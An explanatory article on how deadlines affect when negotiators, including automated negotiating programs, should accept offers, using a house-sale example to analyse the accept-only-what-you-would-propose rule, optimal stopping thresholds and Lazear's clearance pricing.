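# Deadlines and Concession in Negotiation: When a Less Valuable Offer Becomes Worth Accepting

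## Offers, reservation values and deadlines

In bargaining under a deadline, two parties must agree by a fixed time or go without a deal. Economists and psychologists study it, as do computer scientists, who build programs that bargain on people's behalf. Much of the difficulty is that either side may have to decide at any moment whether to accept the current offer or hold out for a better one as time runs out.

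A man is asking $300,000 for his house, and the lowest price he would accept, which he keeps secret, is $250,000. The buyer has bid $265,000, and there is time for one more exchange. He can accept her bid, or he can reject it and name a final price, which she can only accept or reject. If she rejects it, there is no sale. In *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues use the seller's two prices to work out how a negotiator should lower his demands as time runs out. They also give the buyer a secret limit of $280,000.

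### What a deal is worth

To compare deals with one another, and with no deal, the seller needs a common scale. Utility is a number, here from 0 to 1, for how much an outcome is worth to one party. For the seller, Baarslag and colleagues set it at

utility = (price − $250,000) / $50,000

so that a sale at $250,000 is worth 0, a sale at $300,000 is worth 1, and the buyer's bid of $265,000 is worth 0.3. The straight line is a simplification. It makes every extra dollar equally welcome, which would be wrong for a seller who needs $270,000 to clear his debts and cares little about anything beyond that.

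A negotiation that ends without agreement is a break-off. A party's reservation value is what it gets from a break-off, and no sensible party accepts less. The seller is indifferent between keeping the house and selling it for $250,000, so his reservation value is 0, measured as a gain over that price. The buyer's is also 0, measured as a saving below her limit of $280,000. Any price between $250,000 and $280,000 leaves both better off than a break-off. The $30,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal, and the price determines how they divide it. Neither party knows how large the surplus is.

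A reservation value often comes from an option outside the negotiation. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) treats it as a private fallback that a negotiator receives if the deadline passes without a deal. If a second buyer had promised the seller $270,000, the seller's reservation value would be 0.4, and the bid of $265,000 would no longer be worth accepting.

### Making offers and accepting them

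Most formal work uses the alternating-offers protocol. Two parties take turns making offers, and each counter-offer rejects the offer before it. The turns end when one party accepts, when time runs out or, in some versions, when one party walks away. A concession is a move to an offer that is worth less to the party making it. When the seller comes down from $300,000 to $275,000, he concedes half of his utility scale.

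A negotiator in this protocol uses a bidding strategy to choose offers and must also decide when to stop and accept. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, model how a program links these two tasks. When an offer comes in, the program first checks whether the deadline has passed. If there is still time, it computes its planned offer, which it will send as a counter-offer if it rejects the incoming one. The program then applies an acceptance condition, based on the time, the planned offer and the history of bids, to determine whether to accept.

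A negotiator has therefore planned its next offer before it decides whether to accept the opponent's. Among the programs that Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker surveyed, the most common acceptance condition compares the two and accepts any offer at least as good as the planned one, though the protocol doesn't require this. They took programs from a 2010 negotiation tournament, kept the bidding strategies, and replaced the acceptance conditions with others. The tournament had already shown that a program's acceptance condition can go wrong independently of its bidding strategy. A program named Agent Smith came last of seven because its designers had miscoded its acceptance condition.

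### What "rational" means here

In these models, a negotiator is rational if he picks the action with the highest expected utility given his beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. To calculate an action's expected utility, he multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products.

The seller does not know the buyer's limit, but Baarslag and colleagues suppose he thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000. The chance that she accepts a price therefore falls linearly as the price rises, reaching zero at $300,000. If he refuses her bid and names a final price, he could sell for more but is less likely to sell at all. The table shows this tradeoff at several prices, both for this seller and for a more optimistic one who is sure that the buyer can pay at least $250,000.

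| Last price | Utility if accepted | Chance of acceptance, limit $200,000–$300,000 | Expected utility | Chance of acceptance, limit $250,000–$300,000 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $260,000 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.08 | 80% | 0.16 |
| $270,000 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.12 | 60% | 0.24 |
| $275,000 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 50% | 0.25 |
| $280,000 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.12 | 40% | 0.24 |
| $290,000 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.08 | 20% | 0.16 |

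Under either belief the best last price is $275,000, so that is his planned offer. Its prospects are another matter. The first seller expects to lose the sale three times in four, the second only half the time, and the same planned offer is worth twice as much to the second as to the first. (As it happens the buyer would pay $275,000, but he has no way of knowing that.)

A negotiator's fallback affects which offer they should make, as well as the worst offer they should accept. In an example from Florijn and colleagues, Bo and a friend are choosing a restaurant, and Bo has time to make only one proposal. Bo values sushi at 0.9, Italian at 0.5 and fast food at 0.3, and puts the chances that the friend agrees at 20%, 40% and 90%. With nothing to eat if the talks fail, Bo should propose fast food, which has an expected utility of 0.27. A meal in the freezer worth 0.2 makes sushi the best proposal,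 at 0.34, because the friend will probably refuse and Bo would then still have the meal.

The house seller behaves in the same way. Once the second buyer has promised him $270,000, the best final price for him to ask rises from $275,000 to $285,000. The first buyer would refuse that, and the two would fail to agree, even though any price between $270,000 and $280,000 would have suited them both. Rational offers can therefore fail to produce a deal when each side's limit is hidden.

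### Kinds of deadline

The simplest deadline is a limit on the number of rounds. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006), two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie, and neither gets any of it if they haven't agreed after *n* rounds. The 2026 Automated Negotiation League (ANL), a tournament between negotiating programs, also uses a known number of rounds as its deadline. Part of each program's score is based on the utility of its deal minus its reservation value, so a deal at the reservation value earns nothing on that part.

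Other deadlines are set in clock time. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker measure time from 0 to 1 and give both parties a utility of 0 once it reaches 1. In their experiments this span lasted three minutes, and the number of offers the parties could make depended on how fast they replied. A deadline can also be random. In NegMAS, a software platform for running negotiations between programs, a user can set a time limit in seconds, or a probability that the talks will time out at each step or in each second. With a random deadline, no party can be certain that there will be another step. If the risk is 10% at every step, talks have about a 35% chance of lasting beyond ten steps.

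Whether the parties share a deadline, and whether they know about it, matters as much as the deadline's form. The house seller and his buyer face the same deadline, and both know it. Suppose instead that she must find a home by Friday and he could wait until the spring. Her deadline would still end the talks for both of them, but only she would know about it. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, study two parties who each have a firm deadline that the other cannot observe. Making an offer is then risky, because a generous one suggests that its maker is short of time. Hurkens and Vulkan (2015), in *Dynamic matching and bargaining with heterogeneous deadlines*, study a market where traders have different deadlines and are paired at random. They consider both traders who know their partner's deadline and traders who do not.

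Deadlines also differ in how much of the surplus is lost when they pass. In Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings's model all of it is lost, as it is in the house sale if the buyer leaves for good. But many real deadlines remove only part of it. Suppose the buyer's cheap mortgage offer lapses on Friday, and a more expensive one lowers the most she can pay from $280,000 to $270,000. The surplus shrinks from $30,000 to $20,000, but she and the seller can resume talks on Monday. Similarly, litigants who fail to settle before trial can often still settle during it, though they will have spent more on fees by then. A party facing such a deadline should compare the offer in hand with what it expects from later talks, which may be much better than no deal, because a negotiator who treats every deadline as final is too easily pressured into conceding.

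### Deadlines and discounting

Delay can also reduce the value of a deal before any deadline arrives. Economists model this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the deal's value is multiplied for each round of delay. Fatima and colleagues say the value can fall because the good is perishable or because inflation reduces what the price is worth. At a discount factor of 0.9, a pie of size 1 in the first round shrinks to 0.66 by the fifth and 0.39 by the tenth.

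Discounting reduces the value of a deal gradually, while a deadline removes it all at once. A seller who pays for the upkeep of an empty house loses a little every week and has the same reason to hurry in March as in June. A seller whose only buyer leaves on Friday can wait until Thursday without losing anything, but will lose the sale by waiting until Saturday. Fatima and colleagues include both discounting and deadlines in one model, since a negotiator may face both at once. In their model, a pure deadline means that the discount factor is 1 and the pie keeps its full size until the last round.

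A random deadline gives the parties a steady reason to settle, without a final rush. If each step carries a 10% risk of ending the talks and a break-off is worth nothing, a deal one step away is worth 0.9 of the same deal now, exactly as under a discount factor of 0.9.

When delay gradually reduces the value of a deal and there is also a firm deadline, the deadline can matter more. Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases a party's payoff in their model did not depend on its discount factor or its attitude to risk. That result depends on each side having a firm deadline that it keeps private, so it would be rash to extend it to a mortgage offer that only becomes more expensive over time.

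### The last offer

A party that knows an offer is final should accept it if it is worth more than their reservation value, which is what they get by refusing. If the buyer's final offer were $251,000, selling would give the seller a utility of 0.02 and refusing would give him 0, so he should sell.

Fatima and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which only one round remains. The party making the offer proposes to keep the entire pie, and the other agrees because refusing would also leave it with nothing. They acknowledge in a footnote that the other party might refuse such an offer, and that in practice the proposer would have to give up just enough to have it accepted, though the right to make the last offer is still very valuable.

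The conclusion holds only if nothing beyond this one deal is at stake. A builder who sells ten houses a year to the same investor may do well to turn down $251,000, because if he accepted, the investor would know what to bid for the other nine. A seller may also resent the offer so much that refusing it is worth a few thousand dollars to him. Neither is irrational, because the price doesn't reflect everything they get.

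The negotiator must also know that the offer is the last. Both parties can count the rounds if those are limited, but under a time limit it is often unclear which offer is the last. With four seconds left, the seller cannot tell whether his counter-offer will reach the buyer in time for her to answer it, or whether she has another bid ready to send. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, model this by adding a random delay to the transmission of every offer. Their players understand the risk but still wait, and sometimes they miss the deadline.

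*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) shows most clearly how much it matters when the party receiving offers does not know which round it is in. The paper is about organisations, such as a prosecutor's office that sends a different attorney to each meeting, but the reasoning applies to anyone who is unsure whether another offer will come. The other side can offer a quarter of the pie or half of it. A receiver who knows it is the final round accepts a quarter, but one who does not know, and who thinks an offer of half is more likely than not still to come, does better by refusing, provided it loses little by waiting. Sometimes the refused offer turns out to be the last, and both sides get nothing.

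The house seller has no such doubt, but he is not at the final offer either, since he still has one reply. If he refuses the buyer's $265,000, he gives up a guaranteed 0.3 for what he estimates is a one-in-four chance of 0.5.

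## The rule of accepting only what one would propose

The house seller plans to ask for $275,000, which would be worth 0.5 to him, and the buyer's bid of $265,000 is worth 0.3. Many negotiating programs would refuse the bid because they follow the strict rule of accepting an offer only if it is worth at least as much as the one they plan to make.

*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, gives an early formal version of the rule, developed with British Telecom's internal business in mind. A program acting for the customer service division might need a credit check on a new customer. It would bargain with outside suppliers' programs over the price, quality and timing of the check, and over the penalty for breaking the contract. The program scores each issue, then adds up the weighted scores to score the whole contract. Until its deadline, it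 accepts any offer that scores higher than the contract it is about to propose.

Because the program compares whole contracts, it can accept a higher price than it was about to propose if the supplier also promises to finish sooner. Faratin and colleagues point out that the passage of time alone may also lead it to accept a contract it earlier refused. This can happen only if its own demands have come down in the meantime, because the time left affects its decision only through the offer it plans to make.

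### Variants and slack

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker call the strict rule AC_next, because it refers to the program's next offer. They write it in a more general form, with two parameters that can make it more lenient:

accept if α × (utility of the offer received) + β ≥ utility of the planned offer

The strict rule has α = 1 and β = 0. Raising α above 1 inflates the opponent's offer by a percentage, and raising β adds a fixed amount to it. A variant called AC_prev has the same form but compares the opponent's offer with the program's previous offer.

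Suppose a program last proposed a deal worth 0.8 to itself, is about to propose one worth 0.7, and receives an offer worth 0.75. It accepts under AC_next, but under AC_prev it refuses and then proposes a deal worth less to it than the one it just turned down. As long as a program never raises its demands, AC_next accepts everything that AC_prev would, sometimes a turn earlier. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker see no reason to use AC_prev.

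They also surveyed the values that existing programs used. The last column of the table shows the lowest offer each setting would let a program accept when its own next or previous offer is worth 0.8.

| α | β | Programs using AC_next | Programs using AC_prev | Lowest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | FSEGA, Boulware, Conceder, Trade-off, equilibrium strategies | Agent Smith | 0.800 |
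| 1.02 | 0 | IAMhaggler, IAMcrazyHaggler | IAMhaggler, IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.784 |
| 1.03 | 0 | Bayesian Agent | FSEGA, Bayesian Agent | 0.777 |
| 1 | 0.02 | none | ABMP | 0.780 |

Some programs appear more than once because they combine several conditions. IAMhaggler, for example, accepts an offer that passes either test at α = 1.02 or is worth at least 0.88.

These are small allowances. With α at 1.02, the seller would accept about $274,500 when he was planning to ask for $275,000, and with β at 0.02 he would accept $274,000. That helps if the parties are within a thousand dollars of each other, but the buyer has bid $265,000. The allowance also stays the same size however little time remains. Under either condition, as Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker explain, a program relies entirely on its bidding strategy to concede before the deadline. Many strategies don't concede by then, because their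 designers concentrated on modelling the opponent or matching its concessions. In the three researchers' tests, about a fifth of the negotiations under the strict rule ended without a deal.

### The case for the rule

Under the strict rule, a negotiator accepts every offer at least as good as the one he plans to make and refuses every worse one. The two parts of the rule need separate arguments.

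If the seller is about to ask for $275,000 and the buyer offers $276,000, the seller has reason to accept, because even a successful counter-offer would leave him $1,000 worse off. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker describe this as a consensus, in which the parties have already agreed and one of them only has to say so. The argument assumes that a refusal can't lead to anything better than the planned offer, which is usually but not always true.

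The argument for refusing $265,000 starts from the fact that the seller would rather have $275,000. To conclude that he should refuse, he must also assume either that the buyer will agree to $275,000 or that he loses nothing if she doesn't. The strict rule gives no reason to believe either assumption. A price can be worth asking for even if the buyer is unlikely to accept it.

It is consistent to ask for $275,000 and settle for $265,000 in the same minute, because the best amount to ask for can be higher than the least one would accept. Someone who advertises a used car at $9,000 has chosen a price that balances the money against the chance of a sale, and may be delighted to take $8,500 from a buyer standing in the driveway with cash.

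A better practical defence of the strict rule is that a program can follow it without estimating anything about its opponent, whereas the alternative requires estimates that may be badly wrong. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker say these conditions are popular because they are familiar and easy to implement.

### What a refusal is worth

To decide properly, a negotiator has to compare the offer on the table with what he can expect if he refuses it. Let U be the utility of his planned offer and p the chance that the opponent accepts it. Let C be the utility he can expect from playing on if the opponent turns it down. The value of rejecting is then

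R = pU + (1 − p)C

and he should accept any offer worth more than R. Under the strict rule he holds out for U instead. Subtracting one from the other shows how much too high that is:

U − R = (1 − p)(U − C)

The excess is the chance that the planned offer fails, multiplied by what he loses if it does.

Suppose a negotiator plans to ask for 0.8, thinks there is an even chance of getting it, and has an offer of 0.6. With plenty of time left, continuing after a refusal might be worth 0.7. Then C is 0.7 and R is 0.75, so he should refuse 0.6. If this is the last exchange and a break-off is worth nothing, C is 0 and R is only 0.4, so he should accept. Under the strict rule he refuses in both cases, and in the last exchange he gives up a certain 0.6 for a gamble worth 0.4. The rule does little harm when there is plenty of time. He would wrongly refuse an offer of 0.77, for example, but would lose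 only 0.02 by doing so.

C is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it covers everything that might happen later, including the negotiation breaking off. When only one offer remains, C is the reservation value, as it was when Bo could make only one suggestion about dinner. For longer negotiations, Florijn and colleagues apply the same formula repeatedly, working through a planned sequence of offers and ending with the reservation value.

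Suppose Bo can now make two suggestions and still has the meal worth 0.2 in the freezer. The best plan is to suggest sushi and then Italian. If the friend refuses sushi, suggesting Italian is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, so C is 0.32. The whole plan is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.32 ≈ 0.44, which is less than half the 0.9 that Bo would hold out for under the strict rule. If the friend suggests a Thai restaurant that Bo values at 0.6, Bo should apparently say yes.

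But the friend would probably still be willing to go there in five minutes. If so, Bo can suggest sushi and fall back on Thai if the friend says no. C then rises to 0.6 and R to 0.66, so Bo should refuse after all. In any negotiation, if an offer will still be available after a refusal, C is at least as large as that offer's value, and it makes sense to try for something better. So the strict rule causes trouble mainly when an offer might disappear, because the opponent could leave or the deadline could pass. Early in a negotiation this risk is often small, which may be why so many programs follow the rule without much harm.

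The formula also shows that the rule is exact, with R equal to U, if the opponent is certain to accept the planned offer or if a refusal would leave the negotiator with prospects just as good as that offer. Even when R and U are far apart, the rule leads to the same decisions as R would if no offer falls between them.

Sometimes the rule leads a negotiator to accept too soon. This happens when C is greater than U, so that he would be better off if the opponent refused his planned offer. For example, a program that lowers its demands on a fixed schedule may be about to ask for 0.4 while its opponent is conceding quickly and will probably offer 0.6 next time. If the opponent has an even chance of accepting 0.4, R is 0.5, yet under the strict rule the program would accept an offer of 0.45. The mistake is in the planned offer. A negotiator who chooses offers well will never plan one that is worth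 less than playing on, because he could instead ask for something the opponent is sure to refuse and wait for the better offer.

### The seller's answer

The house seller has one reply left and gets nothing if talks break off, so C is 0 and R is the expected utility of asking for $275,000. That is 0.125 if he thinks the buyer's limit could be as low as $200,000, and 0.25 if he is sure it is at least $250,000. The buyer's bid is worth 0.3 to him, so he should accept it in either case.

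To keep their model simple, Baarslag and colleagues have the seller ignore the buyer's bids when estimating her limit. But a buyer who bids $265,000 can presumably pay that much, so her limit must lie between $265,000 and $300,000. If every figure in that range is equally likely, there is a 71% chance that she will pay $275,000. R then becomes 0.36, and he should refuse her bid.

That assumes she will still be there to hear his final price. If he thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that she will leave or get his reply too late, R drops below 0.3 and he should take the $265,000. Under the strict rule he would refuse even if the risk were 90%.

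In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of programs that bargain over freight prices, with six turns for each side. One design directly compares the value of closing a deal now with the value of continuing. A simpler design accepts anything above a threshold that falls over time, and on its last turn accepts any price it is allowed to take. Neither design has to hold out for an offer as good as the one it would propose next.

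### Planning several offers

When more than one offer is left, the seller's planned offer and the value of continuing to negotiate depend on each other, so he has to work them out together. Baarslag and colleagues do this by working backwards from the last offer. In their model, only the seller makes offers, and the buyer accepts any price up to her limit. The seller believes her limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $250,000 and $300,000, which is the more optimistic of the two beliefs above.

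Let V(j) be the value to him of having j offers left. With none left he gets nothing, so V(0) = 0. Now give him one more offer than j, and let x be the utility of the price he names. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − x, since a price worth 0.7 to him, for example, is within her limit 30% of the time. If she refuses, he still has j offers. His expected utility is therefore

x(1 − x) + x × V(j)

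This is largest when x = (1 + V(j)) / 2, which is halfway between the value of playing on and the highest price she might pay. Putting that x back into the formula gives an expected utility of exactly x². If B(j) is the best offer with j left, then

B(j + 1) = (1 + V(j)) / 2 and V(j) = B(j)²

With one offer left, he should ask for (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and his position is worth 0.25. With two left, he should start at (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625, or $281,250, and his position is worth 0.39. The table continues the calculation.

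| Offers left | Planned price | Its utility | Chance of acceptance | Value of continuing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $275,000 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | $281,250 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 3 | $284,766 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 5 | $288,754 | 0.78 | 22% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 10 | $293,055 | 0.86 | 14% | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 100 | $299,060 | 0.98 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.02 |

R is the value of continuing for a seller who is about to send his planned offer, so the last column shows how much too high the strict rule sets his demands. With a hundred offers left, the rule is almost harmless. The buyer will almost certainly turn down $299,060, but the seller loses very little when she does, because 99 offers are worth nearly as much as 100. As the offers run out, each refusal costs him more, and the gap widens even though his prices are falling and she is more likely to accept them.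 The gap is widest at the last offer, where he should accept anything above $262,500 but the rule has him hold out for $275,000.

The gap is even larger if the seller is more doubtful about the buyer. If he believes her limit could be as low as $200,000, the same method gives him a planned offer of 0.78 with ten offers left, but a value of continuing of only 0.58.

(The planned offers in the table also turn up in the theory of optimal stopping, where they are the lowest offers worth accepting from an opponent who bids at random.)

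### Learning from refusals

In the bottom row of the table, the model gives a hundred offers a value of 0.96, which seems too high. If the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $250,000 and $300,000, it averages $275,000. She will never pay more than her limit, so the seller can't expect a utility above 0.5, however many offers he makes.

The model goes wrong because the seller learns nothing from a refusal. When the buyer turns down $293,055, the seller should conclude that her limit is below $293,055. Instead he treats the next offer as though he were making it to a new buyer, whose limit could again be as high as $300,000. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their seller overestimate his prospects, and that the error grows with the number of offers. The model values ten offers at 0.74, but the same ten prices would earn the seller an average of only 0.35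 against a buyer with one fixed limit.

The prices are still useful. Baarslag and colleagues built them into a program and tested it in negotiations of 1 to 100 rounds, against opponents that included the top three programs from a 2012 tournament. It outperformed every other bidding strategy they tried. Its advantage was clearest when only one offer could be made, because many of its rivals still asked for a lot and got no deal. But the test doesn't show that these prices were the best available to a seller who learns.

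Lazear (1984), in *Retail Pricing, the Time Distribution of Transactions, and Clearance Sales*, had already solved a version in which the seller learns. A department store has one designer gown to sell and doesn't know what customers will pay for it. All customers, early or late, place the same value on the gown, and that value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the store can set only one price, it should choose 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. This matches the house seller's last offer.

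With two prices, the store learns something if the gown doesn't sell. If it started at 2/3, it now knows that the value is somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and its best second price is half of that, or 1/3. More generally, if the opening price is x, the second price should be x/2, and customers who have refused x will pay x/2 half the time. The store's expected revenue is

x(1 − x) + x × (1/2) × (x/2) = x − (3/4)x²

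which is largest at x = 2/3, where it comes to 1/3. For the house, the two prices would be about $283,300 and $266,700. The seller who ignores refusals would ask for $281,250 and then $275,000. The seller who learns from them opens a little higher and then comes down much further, because he knows that his opening price was too high for this buyer.

Lazear extends the solution to any number of prices. With T prices, the best ones are evenly spaced, falling from T/(T + 1) to (T − 1)/(T + 1) and so on down to 1/(T + 1). With ten prices, the store starts at 10/11 and ends at 1/11.

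Even spacing makes it easy to compare the planned offer with the value of continuing. If m prices are left, measured in units of 1/(T + 1), the next price is m, the one after it is m − 1, and the last is 1. The customer's value is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 equal intervals, so the store is equally likely to receive each of the amounts m, m − 1, ..., 1, 0. These amounts average m/2, so the planned offer is worth exactly twice the value of continuing at every stage.

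| Offers in all | Ignoring refusals: planned offer | Ignoring refusals: value of continuing | Learning from refusals: planned offer | Learning from refusals: value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Extra time closes the gap when the seller ignores refusals, so it is fair to say that the strict rule fails there only because of the deadline. If he learns from refusals, the gap remains however many offers he has. With a hundred offers to make, he opens at 0.99 because he loses little by trying a high price, though he knows he will probably end up with far less. The gap then comes from both the deadline and his doubt about what the buyer will pay. In absolute terms, it is widest at the start. With ten offers in all, it shrinks from 0.45 before the first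 to 0.05 before the last.

Even long before time runs out, a seller can make a mistake by following the strict rule. Suppose he has ten offers to make to his buyer and is about to open at roughly $295,500, when an investor offers him $275,000 in cash, for today only. Her offer is worth 0.5 and continuing with the buyer is worth 0.45, so he should accept hers, but under the strict rule he would refuse it.

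His doubts matter even more if a refusal could have another cause. Lazear allows for customers who are only browsing and wouldn't buy the gown at any price the store would take. If there is an even chance in each period that only browsers come in, an unsold gown is weaker evidence that the price was too high. The store should then charge 0.6 in the first period and 0.4 in the second. At 0.4, the chance of a sale is one in four, so the value of continuing is 0.1. A store that held out for 0.4 would turn away offers worth almost four times what it could expect by waiting.

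## How the lowest acceptable offer falls as time runs out

Suppose the house seller now waits for bids instead of naming a price. Each buyer makes a single bid, which he must accept or refuse on the spot, and a buyer he refuses doesn't come back. The lowest bid he should accept depends on how many more he expects.

Deciding when to accept an offer is what mathematicians call an optimal stopping problem. Baarslag (2014), in *What to Bid and When to Stop*, illustrates it with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who wrote in 1613 about looking for a second wife among eleven candidates. To spare their feelings, he had to decide on each one before meeting the next. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, apply the same idea to a negotiator who receives a known number of offers. A refused offer is lost unless the opponent repeats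 it, and a negotiator who refuses every offer gets nothing.

In this model, the opponent never accepts the negotiator's counter-offers, so the value of rejecting an offer depends only on the offers still to come.

### Working out the thresholds

Let v_j be the value of rejecting an offer when j more remain. A negotiator should accept any offer worth at least v_j, so v_j is also his acceptance threshold. If no more offers remain, rejecting leaves him with nothing, so v_0 = 0.

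From there he can work backwards. If he refuses with j offers to come, he will next see an offer of some unknown value X. He will then have j − 1 offers to come, and he will take either X or the value of rejecting it, whichever is larger. So

v_j = E[max(X, v_(j−1))]

where E stands for the average over all the values that X might take.

Suppose each bid for the house is equally likely to be anywhere between $250,000 and $300,000, so that X is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Write s for v_(j−1). With probability s the next bid falls short of s, and the seller carries on with prospects worth s. With probability 1 − s he accepts it, and a bid between s and 1 is worth (1 + s)/2 on average. Together these give

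v_j = s² + (1 − s)(1 + s)/2 = 1/2 + s²/2

The table shows the results, along with thresholds for a more complicated negotiation.

| Offers still to come | Threshold, all values equally likely | Lowest house price to accept | Threshold in the tobacco negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.981 | $299,060 | 0.934 |
| 10 | 0.861 | $293,055 | 0.795 |
| 5 | 0.775 | $288,754 | 0.734 |
| 3 | 0.695 | $284,766 | 0.686 |
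| 2 | 0.625 | $281,250 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.500 | $275,000 | 0.573 |
| 0 | 0 | $250,000 | 0 |

The seller should turn down $293,000 when ten more bids are to come, but accept $251,000 when none are. His lowest acceptable offer falls slowly at first and then quickly, with about half of the total drop coming at the last bid. He always sells, because he accepts the last bid whatever it is, but if he expects ten bids in all, there is only about a 6% chance that he refuses the first nine.

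In the tobacco negotiation, a standard test case for programs, England and Zimbabwe bargain over five issues. They want opposite things on two, and the other three have options that suit both. A deal picked at random is therefore seldom very good or very bad for either side. To find the thresholds, a program scores every possible deal and averages over those scores instead of over the whole range from 0 to 1. Compared with thresholds based on the whole range, its threshold should be higher with one offer to come, because a terrible last offer is unlikely, and lower with a hundred to come, because a superb offer is also unlikely.

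### Fallbacks and the cost of waiting

To account for a positive reservation value, Baarslag and colleagues set v_0 to that value and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. If another buyer has promised the seller $270,000, v_0 is 0.4. This promise raises his threshold from $275,000 to $279,000 when one bid is still to come, but by less than $300 when ten are, because he will need the promised offer only if he rejects all ten bids.

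Waiting can also cost money. Baarslag and Hindriks subtract a cost C from v_j at each step to account for this, though they set it to zero in their experiments. Suppose the seller pays $1,000, or 0.02 on his utility scale, for each further bid he waits for. His threshold then never rises above 0.8, or $290,000, however many buyers are still to come. If he already has an offer worth 0.8, the next bid has a 20% chance of being better, by 0.1 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.02, equal to the cost.

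### One threshold for every offer

Some programs accept any offer above a fixed threshold, whatever the time. If a program uses the threshold α and receives N offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, its expected utility is

(1 − α^N) × (1 + α)/2

which is the chance that at least one offer reaches α multiplied by the average value of an offer that does. With two offers, Baarslag and Hindriks find that the best fixed threshold is 1/3, which is worth 0.593. The best changing threshold is 0.5 for the first offer and 0 for the last, and it is worth 0.625. For the house seller the difference is about $1,600.

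A threshold of 1/3 is too low for the first offer, since a negotiator who accepts 0.4 could have expected 0.5 by waiting. The same threshold is too high for the last offer, because refusing it leaves him with nothing. If he uses 1/3 for both, both offers fall below it one time in nine and there is no deal.

With a hundred offers, the best fixed threshold is 0.948, which yields an average of 0.969, compared with 0.981 for a threshold that falls as offers run out. A negotiator with plenty of time can therefore do nearly as well with a fixed demand, at least if the offers are random. Lowering the demand matters most when few offers remain.

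### Why the best prices to ask for are the same

The prices in the table also appear in the seller's plan for making offers himself. For example, $281,250 is both the lowest bid he should accept with two bids to come and the price he should ask with two offers to make.

Baarslag and colleagues prove that the seller's best offers and his thresholds form identical sequences when a break-off is worth nothing. Substituting V(j) = B(j)² into the earlier formula for the seller's best offer gives B(j + 1) = 1/2 + B(j)²/2. The thresholds follow the same rule, and both sequences start at 1/2. Whether the seller is setting a price or a minimum bid, a higher figure means a better deal if he gets one but a smaller chance of getting one.

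A seller does better by receiving offers than by making them. If he asks for 0.625, he never gets more than that, but if he accepts any bid above 0.625, many of the bids he accepts will be well above it. With ten buyers left, receiving offers is worth 0.861 to him, compared with 0.74 for making them.

The lowest offer to accept equals the best offer to make, but this match doesn't support the strict rule, because the first is for someone who only receives offers and the second is for someone who only makes them. A seller about to name his last price should still accept less than he plans to ask for. The match also disappears when he has a fallback. If he has been promised $270,000, he should ask for $285,000 in his last offer, but accept as little as $279,000 when one more bid is to come.

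### Offers that improve or worsen over time

Most opponents don't make equally good offers from start to finish. Baarslag and Hindriks extend the model to an opponent whose offers fall within a range that shifts from round to round. Suppose the next offer is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b, and again write s for v_(j−1). If s lies inside that range,

v_j = s + (b − s)² / (2(b − a))

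If s is at or above b, the next offer can't exceed s, so v_j is s. If s is at or below a, the negotiator will certainly accept the next offer, so v_j is the average offer, (a + b)/2.

For example, two buyers might each make three bids for the house. Their bids come from the same three ranges, but one buyer's bids tend to rise and the other's to fall.

| Bids to come after this one | Rising bids: range | Lowest to accept | Falling bids: range | Lowest to accept |
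|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $260,000–$280,000 | $280,625 | $270,000–$290,000 | $275,625 |
| 1 | $265,000–$285,000 | $280,000 | $265,000–$285,000 | $270,000 |
| 0 | $270,000–$290,000 | $250,000 | $260,000–$280,000 | $250,000 |

An opening bid of $278,000 is well worth accepting from the buyer whose bids are falling. The seller should refuse any opening bid from the buyer whose bids are rising, even $278,000, because waiting for that buyer's last bid alone would bring $280,000 on average. The seller gains by waiting when the buyer concedes, so the lowest acceptable offer barely falls until the last bid, when it drops sharply.

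In either case, the thresholds never rise as time runs out. As long as a negotiator loses nothing by waiting, having one more offer to come can't make him worse off, since he can always refuse it. If he could foresee every offer exactly, each threshold would equal the best offer still ahead, and he would wait for that one.

### Tests with and without a forecast

Baarslag and Hindriks first tested the thresholds against Random Walker, a program that proposes deals at random and, in these tests, never accepted an offer. Because Random Walker ignores counter-offers, they gave their own program the simplest possible bidding strategy, which was to always demand its best deal. They compared their program with every program from the 2010 and 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competitions (ANAC) and averaged the results over 5,000 runs.

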